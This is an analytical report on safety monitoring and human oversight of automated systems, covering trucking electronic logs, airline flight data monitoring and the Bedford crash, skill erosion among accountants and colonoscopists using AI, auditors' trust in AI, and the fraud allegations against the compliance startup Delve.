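The logging mandate has made broader tracking of drivers cheaper, because carriers had to buy a connected device anyway and vendors sell the tracking along with it. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* calls the mandate the backbone for corporate surveillance of drivers. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* presents the same trend as good for safety. It quotes an analyst, Bryan, who found that speeding violations had fallen across the industry and credited carriers' new access to data on their trucks'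 speed. He did not dispute the crash result. His explanation rests partly on conversations with fleet managers, and the fall is hard to reconcile with the earlier version of the study, in which violation counts rose even at large carriers.

Independent tests of older cameras are more useful. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech tested one system at two trucking companies and reported the results in *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors in commercial vehicle operations* (2011). The camera saved a clip when a driver braked or swerved suddenly. Drivers got no feedback for the first four weeks, and then managers used the clips to coach them for the next 13 weeks. Risky events per mile fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other.

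Coaching seems to have mattered more than the equipment. Bell and colleagues, at the US government's institute for workplace safety, compared two kinds of feedback in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers* (2017). Warning lights in the cab reduced risky driving significantly more than no feedback only when a supervisor also coached the drivers.

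Cameras, like the logging devices, can improve the behavior they record, at least for a few months. Neither study showed that crashes fell or tested today's AI cameras, which detect more kinds of behavior and give spoken warnings.

The dependence on coaching is a bigger problem for the reply, because displacement was strongest among carriers with one truck. At these carriers, the driver is usually also the owner and safety manager, and is the person who needs the money. The camera's alerts would go to someone who already knows how fast the truck was going. An insurer or a large customer could receive the alerts instead and impose consequences, but few owner-operators are likely to volunteer for that, and one who did could still look for another insurer after a bad month.

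Drivers monitored by cameras can also save time in other ways. A driver who can neither speed nor drive more than 11 hours may skip the brake check before setting off, or record two hours of loading as rest. More surveillance may also weaken drivers' own motivation to take care, as the researchers suspected the hospital badges had done to staff.

A speed limiter is a control that stops a truck from going above a set speed, without anyone having to read alerts. The OOIDA Foundation, the research arm of an owner-operators' association that opposed the logging mandate, warned that safety advocates might use the study to argue for limiters, according to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*. A limiter would prevent the highest speeds, but a driver in a hurry could still follow too closely or drive too fast for a wet road.

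Scott and colleagues suggested making the hours rules more flexible, so that a delay at a warehouse would cost small carriers less. Paying drivers for waiting time would also reduce the pressure and need no new device. If the warehouse paid for the four-hour wait, the driver in the example would lose much less by averaging 54 mph and stopping for the night 110 miles short.

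## Flight data monitoring in aviation

In flight data monitoring, an airline routinely checks the data recorded by its aircraft against set limits and procedures. Airlines generally use the data to correct risky habits, not to punish anyone. American regulators call the practice flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) and leave it voluntary. Elsewhere it is often compulsory. Flight Safety Foundation's *Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) announced that non-punitive monitoring would become an international standard on January 1, 2005, for operators of some commercial aircraft.

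### From the recorder to the training program

*Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, describes how a typical American program works. Besides the crash-proof recorder required by law, many aircraft carry a quick access recorder, which stores flight data on a removable card. Some models record more than 2,000 measurements, including speed, altitude and the position of the controls. In 2004, mechanics typically collected the cards every 3 to 20 days, although some aircraft could already send the data wirelessly.

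Software then looks for events, which are moments when a measurement crosses a threshold the airline has chosen, such as a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute during the approach to landing. An airline can also set several levels of severity. For example, it might count all banks steeper than 45 degrees to see whether they are becoming more common, but investigate individual flights only when the bank reaches 60 degrees.

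An analyst checks whether each event is valid, because a faulty sensor or a legitimate maneuver can produce a false one. For example, an aircraft may appear to stray from its approach path because the crew is switching to a parallel runway. A monitoring team of airline staff and pilots' representatives reviews the valid events and recommends what to do.

Early in the process, the software hides details that could identify the crew. Only a gatekeeper, usually a captain chosen by the pilots' union, can link a flight to its pilots, and only for a limited time. The team needs the gatekeeper's consent to follow up with a pilot, and the gatekeeper normally contacts the pilot. The pilot can supply facts that the recorder lacks, such as a late instruction from air traffic control.

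Most of the value of flight data monitoring comes from combining data from many flights. For example, if crews on every type of aircraft descend too fast at one airport, the approach procedure there may be at fault, but if only crews on one type do, the airline might look at the training for that type. After changing the procedure or the training, the airline can use the same measurement to see whether fast descents become less common.

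### The check that the Bedford crew had stopped making

On the night of May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, during an attempted takeoff. All seven people on board died. The crew had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the airplane is parked. A flight-control check after starting the engines would have revealed the mistake. In this check, a pilot moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder as far as they go in each direction.

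The airplane's quick access recorder held data from 176 takeoffs by the same two pilots over nine months, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015). The pilots made a complete check before two of the takeoffs, a partial check before 16, and no check before the other 158, including the last.

The operator, SK Travel, had no monitoring program, so nobody had been looking at the data. It employed only the two pilots and a flight attendant. Under its manual, pilots had to complete every checklist and could be dismissed for willfully ignoring procedures, but the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing this, was one of the two pilots. The company had passed outside safety audits in 2010 and 2012. The 2012 auditors confirmed that it had suitable checklists and that the pilots used them in annual simulator tests, but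 they did not observe a flight because none was scheduled.

The pilots had probably not always skipped the check. A contract pilot who had flown with one of them several years earlier said that the pilot had made a complete check every time. The NTSB suspected "procedural drift", in which people repeat a check that never finds anything, come to see it as unimportant and eventually drop it. These two pilots flew almost exclusively with each other, whereas pilots at a large airline often fly with new colleagues, who may notice a missing step.

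Monitoring would have found the omission easily, since software only has to test whether three surfaces moved fully before takeoff. It is less certain that monitoring would have prevented the crash. The obvious person at SK Travel to receive the alert was the chief pilot, who was part of the crew, so someone outside the crew would have had to see it and persuade the owners to act.

Another safety control failed. Gulfstream had designed a mechanism to keep the throttles almost closed while the gust lock was on. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved three to four times as far as intended. The FAA had approved the mechanism from engineering drawings, without a functional test. Monitoring would probably not have revealed the flaw, because it mattered only when a crew tried to take off with the lock on and so could not show up in data from normal flights.

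### How common was the omission?

The NTSB found no data on how often business-jet crews skipped the flight-control check before takeoff, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) analyzed flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types from 2013 to 2015.

| Check before takeoff | Flights | Share |
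|---|---|---|
| Complete | 118,375 | 82.34% |
| Partial | 22,458 | 15.62% |
| None | 2,923 | 2.03% |
| **Total** | **143,756** | |

Some of the partial checks may have been nearly complete, because a pilot who moved the rudder most of the way would count as having made a partial check. The flights without any check are harder to excuse.

All of this data came from operators that already had monitoring programs, and only 1% of business operators had one. Their crews still failed to make a complete check before more than one flight in six. The recorders had captured the omissions, but few if any of the programs seem to have been counting them. The rate of incomplete checks among the other 99% of operators could well be higher, because operators that volunteer for monitoring are probably more careful than average.

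The crash had little lasting effect on these crews. Before it, they made no check on an average of 2.80% of flights. The average fell to 1.47% after the NTSB's preliminary report, but the rate had risen again to about 2% by the end of 2015. The overall rate of incomplete or missing checks was 17.66% up to the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months after it.

The reasons for the omissions remained unknown, according to Flying's *NBAA Reports on Bizav Flight Crew Non-Compliance*. The researchers could not ask the crews because the data did not identify them.

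### Giving up punishment to get the data

The FAA began a trial of flight data monitoring in 1995. Airlines and pilots' unions liked it, but said they would stop taking part unless the law limited how the agency could use the data. The FAA first proposed to give up punitive action but keep the right to take what it called remedial action. The industry objected strongly, and Congress had already told the agency to offer broader protection. The FAA's final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), bars the agency from using data from an approved program in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". The legal protections took about ten years of discussion and rulemaking to develop, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

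In return, an airline must have procedures for correcting problems and must share combined data with the FAA. The agency can withdraw its approval if the airline fails to correct a continuing pattern of violations, and the airline loses protection for any data it collects afterward. The FAA can still punish violations that its own inspectors discover, and it can send inspectors wherever the combined data suggest a problem. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) keeps the shared data confidential.

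The rule restricts only the regulator. Pilots may worry just as much about their employer, which is one reason airlines negotiate agreements with unions on how the program will run.

Supporters argue that these protections reduce the motive to game the data. If an airline punished pilots for hard landings, a pilot could avoid a penalty by floating farther along the runway for a softer touchdown, which leaves less room to stop. This would be a form of offense displacement, like the speeding that followed electronic logs in trucks. A pilot who expects no punishment has less reason to do this and more reason to tell the gatekeeper what happened.

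The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, an FAA filing, reports that 12 American operators had programs in 2001 and 57 had them by 2026, and that the Air Line Pilots Association supports the program. This shows that pilots accept monitoring on these terms. Showing that the terms reduce gaming would require comparing similar airlines with and without them.

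### Repeated misconduct and combined data

Critics can object that the same protections shelter pilots who repeatedly ignore the rules. The exception for deliberate acts only partly answers this objection. The NTSB concluded that the Bedford crew's omissions were intentional, but it had data from 176 takeoffs by two known pilots. Data from a single flight would have shown only that the controls had not moved, which could also happen if a pilot forgot to check them.

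Combined data can hide such a pattern. The aircraft in the NBAA study averaged about 380 flights each. If nine of the 379 had crews who skipped the whole check about 90% of the time, as the Bedford crew did, those nine could account for nearly all of the 2,923 flights without any check. The same total could come from hundreds of crews who each forgot occasionally. An operator would want to confront the nine crews in the first case and perhaps redesign the checklist in the second, but it can't tell from the overall 2% rate which case it has.

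An airline could give each pilot a permanent code, so that the monitoring team could see when the same pilot had repeated events without seeing a name. The gatekeeper could then speak to the pilot, and the union agreement could specify what happens if the events continue. This would not work at an operator as small as SK Travel, where everyone would know whose code it was.

Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that an airline will fix it. Most airlines tell crews to abandon an unstable approach, such as one that is too fast or too steep, and try again. Yet airline monitoring data from around 2011, which the NTSB cites, showed that crews continued 97% of such approaches to a landing. Some of the limits that define an unstable approach may have been stricter than safety required. But if the airlines believed the limits were right, they had not got crews to follow them despite having years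 of data.

### Has monitoring reduced accidents?

Good evidence shows that flight data monitoring finds hazards. FAA (1998) reported that the American trial had documented unstable approaches, hard landings and how well crews complied with standard procedures. The evidence that monitoring prevents accidents is much weaker. The FAA wrote in its 2004 guidance that wide adoption "could have significant potential" to reduce accident rates. It used the same words in its 2026 filing, after more than 20 years of further experience.

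Accidents are too rare for one airline's record to establish whether flight data monitoring works. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and its risk of a serious accident is one in five million flights. It has about a 37% chance of having no serious accidents in a decade. If monitoring halved the risk, that chance would rise to 61%, so an accident-free decade would be weak evidence that monitoring worked.

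Combining data from many airlines would help with the small numbers, but it would not separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of other changes. Airlines adopted monitoring alongside better training, better warning systems and newer aircraft, and those that volunteered early may have been safer already. There are also few airlines left to compare them with. Operators that share voluntary safety data of some kind with the FAA's national program now account for 99% of operations in American airspace.

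Events more common than accidents would make a better test of flight data monitoring. If an airline redesigned the approach at one airport because crews were descending too fast, it could compare the change in fast descents there with the change at similar airports. Researchers would still have to estimate how many accidents the redesign prevented.

### Finding unusual flights without preset limits

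Airlines tend to set thresholds for problems they already know about, often from an earlier accident. Researchers have worked for years on statistical monitors that pick out unusual flights instead. An MIT thesis, *Anomaly detection in airline routine operations using flight data recorder data*, compared such methods with ordinary thresholds on 25,519 Airbus A320 flights.

*A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2025), from the University of Malta, tested a method called the local outlier factor. The method treats each flight as a point in a space of many measurements and checks whether that point is more isolated than its neighbors. A landing approach that would be odd at most airports can therefore count as normal if it resembles a small group of other flights. The study found that a modified version produced fewer false alarms and needed less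 tuning than the alternatives. Industry experts checked the results.

Later that year the Malta team tested neural networks in *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Deep Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2025). The networks learned to compress and then reconstruct data from normal flights, so a badly reconstructed flight was probably unusual. The team used 132 measurements from the last three minutes of 2,500 flights. The best network kept a memory of earlier moments and gave more weight to the moments that mattered most. It worked across three airports, whereas the older methods often need adjusting for each airport.

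These results are promising, but the test was narrow. The flights came from only three aircraft, in a NASA collection from 2001 to 2003 and 2010. The team also used its earlier method to choose the normal flights for training, so the networks might miss any risky habit that the earlier method had classified as normal.

*Pneuma* (2026) offers newer data, with 71,451 flight records from December 2021 to June 2026, but its labels concern faults in one group of aircraft systems, not crew mistakes. *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026) is more relevant to monitoring crews. It uses 16,000 final approaches, some of which experts had labeled because the crew extended the flaps late. The researchers trained the model without these labels, so they could use them to check what it found. However, this tested the model only on a mistake that experts already knew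 to look for.

A threshold alert shows which limit the crew crossed. An anomaly score may show only that the flight was unusual, so someone who understands flying has to work out why and whether it was dangerous. The MIT researcher built special charts to make this review less laborious. If an airline with 1,500 flights a day flagged 1% of them and each took 40 minutes to review, the work would take ten hours a day. The airline would still need threshold alerts for known dangers.

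AI might do some of the sorting. *GURU* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that sorts air traffic anomalies into data errors, operational issues, safety issues and routing issues. The system gives a confidence level and the evidence for each choice, so an analyst can check its reasoning. Its developers have tried it on recorded traffic but have not yet evaluated it under realistic operating conditions.

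A simple fixed rule would have worked better for this check than an anomaly detector, which could easily have missed the Bedford crew's habit of not completing it. In that airplane's data, the two complete checks were the unusual events. A model trained on many operators' flights might have flagged the missing checks, because only about 2% of flights had none. It would have been less likely to flag partial checks, which were about eight times as common. It would also have had to examine the minutes before takeoff, whereas the Malta neural networks and the 2026 flap study looked only at landings.

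## An accounting firm that lost the skill it had automated

The NTSB suspected that the Bedford pilots had stopped doing their flight-control check because it never found anything. Accountants at a firm in Northern Europe stopped checking a computer's work for much the same reason, and after seven years they could no longer do that work properly themselves. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the firm under the pseudonym AccComp.

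AccComp's software did bookkeeping rather than monitoring, but the accountants were supposed to check its reports before filing them, and that check was a safety control. People who oversee an automated monitor also have to judge the output of a system that is usually right.

### What the software did

AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books for other companies. Its work includes accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose cost a company spreads over several years as depreciation. In AccComp's country, the accounts and the tax return can use different depreciation figures, and the accountant must track the difference.

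Suppose a machine costs €100,000. The company writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. The tax deductions are €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second, so after two years they exceed the write-offs in the accounts by €23,750. If nobody records such gaps for several years, a mismatch becomes very hard to trace to its source.

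In 2008 AccComp bought a program, which the researchers call FAMSyst, to replace much of the manual work. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method. FAMSyst calculated the rest, kept up with changes in tax law and produced a report that looked like the tax office's form. It also suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask.

In 2015 managers replaced FAMSyst with a single system for all of the firm's accounting. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The one colleague whose job was to keep up with the rules disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because FAMSyst had always done it and some of the accountants had not known that it did. AccComp had to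 call in consultants from FAMSyst's maker to reconstruct the figures.

### How the accountants lost the skill

The accountants had good reasons to rely on FAMSyst. The manual work was slow, the software's reports were accurate, and the tax office's frequent questions almost stopped. But the accountants no longer practiced the calculations, and they gradually lost track of what the software was doing. FAMSyst could display the logic behind its figures, but they rarely looked. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself," said one of them, Amy. (The names are pseudonyms too.) She often tuned out during internal training because the software already handled whatever the trainer was explaining.

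The accountants then became less careful about checking the reports. They were legally responsible for the reports but filed them without examining them further. When the tax agency asked a question, an accountant named Mary pasted in the answer FAMSyst suggested. The less the accountants understood, the more effort it would have taken to question a report or work without the software, so they relied on it even more.

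Their managers went through a similar cycle. FAMSyst saved time and caused no visible problems, so the managers saw little need to require training. They sent the designated expert to outside courses but only encouraged the others to go, and they never tested anyone's knowledge.

FAMSyst was so reliable that nobody noticed the loss. If it had made a mistake every month, weak checking would have led to wrong tax returns and complaints. Instead, everything the managers could see improved while the skill declined. The tax office's questions might have exposed the problem, but the software supplied the answers. After the change of system, the head of the unit asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report. Asking the same question in 2012 would have taken a minute and might have revealed the problem three years earlier.

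The accountants recovered by studying old client files, software manuals and tax law. Managers made training compulsory and had the staff write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The firm's accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024). He could be right, since seven years of accurate reports and saved hours may outweigh the trouble that followed. The study doesn't total the harm. The balance would be worse in work where a mistake can kill someone before anybody has time to relearn the job.

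### What one firm can establish

The researchers interviewed 16 people, some of them several times, but only four had experienced the loss themselves. Those four described events from memory, and nobody had measured their skills before, during or after the FAMSyst years. Two of them had joined around the time FAMSyst arrived and had never learned the finer points, so they never had part of the "lost" skill. The firm also made the problem worse by switching systems without knowing what the old one did, and then losing its expert.

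The case shows that some popular safeguards can fail together. AccComp's accountants lost the skill even though the firm had software with built-in explanations, a training program, and professionals who were legally responsible for the result. The case can't establish how common skill erosion is, because the researchers found it by chance during a broader study of automation, and they note that few firms would willingly disclose such a problem.

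FAMSyst followed fixed rules and rarely made mistakes. Today's language models make more mistakes, which might keep reviewers alert. But they can also explain wrong answers fluently and take over far more tasks than depreciation, including much of the work inside AI companies. We can't tell from this case which of these differences matters more.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Medical researchers have made the kind of measurements that AccComp lacked. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live picture. Many randomized trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with the software, especially very small ones, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. What happens to doctors' detection when the software is off is a separate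 question.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI into routine practice. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, a total of 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be quite small.

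Nobody assigned patients to AI at random. If doctors tended to use AI for patients at higher risk, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but only for those in the records. Two three-month periods can also differ because of the season or some other change at the clinics.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers used a slightly different measure, counting examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, whether or not it was an adenoma.

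| Share of examinations that found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it for other patients | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a modest loss, but a fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. The less experienced group's result is harder to interpret, because they gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

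The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In Norway, AI made no significant difference to what the experienced doctors found, so they may never have come to depend on it. Also, the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI help. A doctor who is used to prompts may search less actively for a while and then recover the habit, which would be a much smaller problem than forgetting how to recognize an adenoma.

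### Wrong output, silence and lost ability

Three different failures can look alike. The first is accepting a wrong output, as Mary would have done if FAMSyst had suggested a wrong answer for the tax office. The second is failing to look for a problem when the system flags none. AccComp's new software never prompted for the depreciation differences, and nobody noticed the omission until outsiders complained. Both are forms of automation bias and can happen to someone who is still able to do the work. The third is losing the ability to judge, which had also happened to the accountants. They could not correct the mismatches without help, even after the tax agency had pointed them out.

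A manager would need a separate test for each failure. Giving reviewers a report with a wrong figure shows whether they accept bad output. Giving them a report with a missing entry shows whether they look beyond what the system displays. The manager has to take the system away to find out whether they can still judge for themselves. An accountant might do well on the last test and badly on the others, because someone who knows how to calculate a figure may still not recalculate it after 500 correct reports.

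### Auditors who trust AI too little

Auditors can also make the opposite error and give AI evidence too little weight. Suppose a bank's managers value its loans at €100 million, and a specialist at the audit firm values them at €90 million. The auditor must decide how large a correction to propose. In an experiment reported in *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors contradictory evidence of this sort, telling some that it came from a human specialist and others that it came from their firm's AI system. The AI group proposed smaller corrections, particularly when the managers had based their estimate on relatively objective inputs.

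An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, links the result to research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to discount advice from a computer more than identical advice from a person. The experiment is good evidence that auditors treat the two sources unequally, but it can't show which group was closer to the right amount, since auditors may trust human specialists too much. It also predates the spread of chatbots, and auditors who now use AI every day may distrust it less.

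Later work suggests that the aversion depends on circumstances. A study by two of the same researchers, summarized by Gies College of Business (2025), found that how a firm described its AI's ability to adapt influenced how much people relied on the AI. *How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* tested managers at audited companies. Managers whose own companies used AI accepted larger corrections when the auditor had used AI than when the auditor had not.

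Convenience may explain why people over-trusted AI in one study and under-trusted it in the other, though neither study tested this. FAMSyst gave the accountants a finished report, which was what they wanted. The AI in the experiment contradicted a client's managers, and acting on it would have meant an argument. If convenience is the reason, that is bad news for monitoring, because alerts create work and conflict, and their absence doesn't. Reviewers who doubt alerts and trust their absence would miss violations the AI flagged as well as ones it didn't.

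### Has AI made audits better?

The best-known evidence that AI has improved auditing comes from an earlier generation of AI. Fedyk and colleagues (2022), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, used employees' résumés to estimate how much 36 large audit firms had invested in AI specialists. They then looked at restatements, in which a company corrects accounts that its auditor had already approved. A typical increase in AI investment (one standard deviation) was associated with a 5% lower chance of a restatement. This is a relative change, so 40 restatements per 1,000 audits would become 38. The firms also employed 3.6% fewer accountants after three years and 7.1% fewer after four.

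Firms that hired AI specialists may also have been improving in other ways, and restatements include only the errors that somebody found. Even so, the study looked at the quality of real audits, which most surveys of AI in auditing do not. The staffing result also matters for skill, because if firms save money by hiring fewer junior accountants, fewer people will have done the basic work by the time they are senior enough to review it.

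The *Thematic Review* (2025) by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, examined how the six largest firms approve automated tools, some of which include AI. It found that most firms had well-established procedures for testing a tool before auditors used it, but only two recorded the tool's limitations in the approval documents. The firms were still developing ways to monitor how much auditors used the tools and how the tools affected audit quality. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) quotes the review's finding that there was "no formal monitoring" to quantify that effect. KPMG's head of audit quality in Britain replied that the effect was "a subjective matter" and that the firm carefully tracked adoption.

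Adoption figures don't show how a tool affects audit quality, because auditors could use a poor tool on every audit. That effect is hard to measure, but it isn't entirely subjective. A firm could introduce a new tool on a random half of suitable audits, have experienced auditors repeat part of the work on a sample from each half, and count the errors they find.

In March 2026 the FRC followed up with its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which covers language models and AI agents. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), firms should monitor how their AI tools affect audit quality, and the people who review AI output should be competent to spot its deficiencies and alert to automation bias. This is sensible, but a firm can't meet the requirement just by naming a reviewer, because accountants can lose the skill while keeping the right job titles, as AccComp's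 did.

Internal auditors, who work inside the companies they check, often don't measure the value of AI either. Markovic (2026), in *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet*, reports polls by the research firm Gartner in which 93% of audit leaders and auditors used AI to some extent, but only 15% said their department had formal, routine uses for it. Of 142 heads of internal audit, 54% had not started to measure AI's value. The most common obstacle, named by 48%, was that nobody had made clear how auditors should use the tools.

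So far, auditors use AI more for writing than for judging. In the Gartner data, 60% used it to prepare for audits and 60% to draft findings or reports, while 30% used it for audit testing. Even that 30% is far above the 4% of companies that told Deloitte they used AI to test financial controls, perhaps because Gartner counted anyone who had tried it. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) gives a similar figure for overall use and reports that 77% of internal audit departments include assessments of AI in their audit plans.

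Those assessments do find errors. Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, surveyed executives and finance staff in May 2026. According to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, 26% of the executives said internal audits had caught AI errors that had already reached investors, other outsiders or the board. Yet 84% of the executives were at least somewhat confident that AI output in an annual report would be accurate without human review, a figure also reported in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*. At least 10% of the executives therefore knew of such errors and were still at least somewhat confident.

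### Remedies for lost judgment

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave testing remedies to future research, but they offer a way to spot the problem early. Because skill is hard to measure, they suggest checking whether people still follow what the software is doing, keep up with the rules and examine the output.

**Regular work without the system** has the most direct support. AccComp's accountants regained their skill by doing the job by hand. But the Polish doctors also practiced regularly, performing 648 examinations without AI in the three months after its introduction, about 34 each, and they still found fewer adenomas than before. If AI caused that fall, mixing some unaided work with assisted work is not enough to prevent it. Longer breaks from the system might work better. The Norwegian result fits that idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that those doctors had lost no skill.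 An accounting firm could have each accountant prepare one client's figures by hand every year and compare them with the software's. The firm would learn from any mismatch, whether the accountant or the software was wrong.

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** has some experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs that push people to think for themselves, including one in which they decided before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, although people liked them less. The experiment was short and online, so it can't show that the method preserves a skill for years. Judging first might also make people more likely to reject correct suggestions. An auditor who has already written down €98 million may be even less willing to accept the AI's €90 million. A reviewer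 who sees only the cases a monitor has flagged already knows the monitor's opinion, so they would need a mixture of flagged and unflagged cases with the labels hidden.

**Seeded errors** are mistakes that a manager plants to see whether reviewers catch them. Part of the case for them comes from research on rare targets. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting errors makes them more common, which may keep reviewers looking. However, this is an inference from a laboratory task, and reading a tax report is quite different from searching a picture.

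The stronger argument for seeded errors is that they let a manager measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. If a reliable system makes only two mistakes a year, the manager can't tell. If the manager plants 20 and the reviewers catch 12, their catch rate is probably between 36% and 81%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the check misses a substantial share of errors. Before the reports go out, someone has to remove the planted errors that reviewers missed. Whoever plants them also has to know the work well enough to invent plausible mistakes, which gets harder at a firm like AccComp every year the test is put off.

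## Delve and automated security certification

AccComp's accountants gained nothing from a wrong tax report and filed the software's figures because they trusted them. Security certification has a different weakness, because the company being examined wants to pass and usually pays for the examination. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American startup that sold AI-assisted compliance software, of fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions in advance. Delve denied the accusations.

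### What a SOC 2 report covers

A business that hands its customers' data to a cloud provider can't easily inspect the provider's security, so it asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. An outside accountant examines the provider's controls in one or more of five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report gives an opinion on the controls at a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Forvis Mazars' *SOC Audit Using Third Party Assurance Together* (2026) lists regulators, lenders, investors and boards among those who rely on SOC reports.

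In the United States, only a licensed accountant may sign a SOC 2 report, which offers the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. An official of the AICPA, the accountants' institute, explained this in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* and stressed that the report is not a certification, although many people call it one. Two companies can both have SOC 2 reports even though their accountants examined quite different controls.

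Clients used to send their accountants dozens of screenshots or spreadsheets as evidence. Compliance software now connects to the client's systems and copies records into a dashboard that the accountant can read, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. For example, if a second engineer must approve each software change, the tool can list every change and who approved it. The accountant still has to decide what to test, check that the list is complete and judge whether any exceptions matter.

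As with the daily tests at Siemens, the evidence is more complete and current than a yearly sample. If the software compares the payroll with the list of active accounts every night, by the next morning it can flag anyone who has left the company but can still log in.

The software also helps small companies. A startup with ten employees may need a SOC 2 report to win its first large customer, but it has nobody whose job is to collect screenshots. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) credits automated platforms with making the process significantly more efficient and accessible.

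But software can't check some controls by reading a system setting. A rule may require the board to discuss security every year, or staff to rehearse their response to a break-in. The main evidence for these controls is a document that somebody wrote. Software can store that document or supply a template for it. Much of the dispute over Delve concerns such documents.

### The allegations and the denial

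Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The company claims more than 1,700 customers. The fraud accusations appeared in DeepDelver's *Delve*, a long online post whose pseudonymous author worked for one of those customers. The post drew on a spreadsheet of clients' audit reports that the author says Delve had left open to the public. Delve disputed the main points in its *Response to Misleading Claims*.

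| Allegation | Delve's reply | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions for them. | Licensed auditors test the controls themselves and issue the final reports. | The edit history of each report and the auditors' own working papers |
| Delve supplied fabricated evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place. | These were templates, which customers had to review and change. | The share of customers who submitted the documents unchanged, and whether the meetings happened |
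| Almost all recent clients went through two audit firms that approved reports without real checks. | Customers can choose their own auditor, and the firms in Delve's network are accredited and widely used. | The hours each firm spent on each client |
| Most of the "integrations" were forms for uploading screenshots. | Delve supports more than 120 automated integrations and subservices. | Connection logs from customers' accounts |

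IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes allegations that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports allegedly had identical auditor conclusions, with the same word missing from one sentence. Delve replied that overlap is normal because customers adopt a fixed set of controls and the auditors provide the templates.

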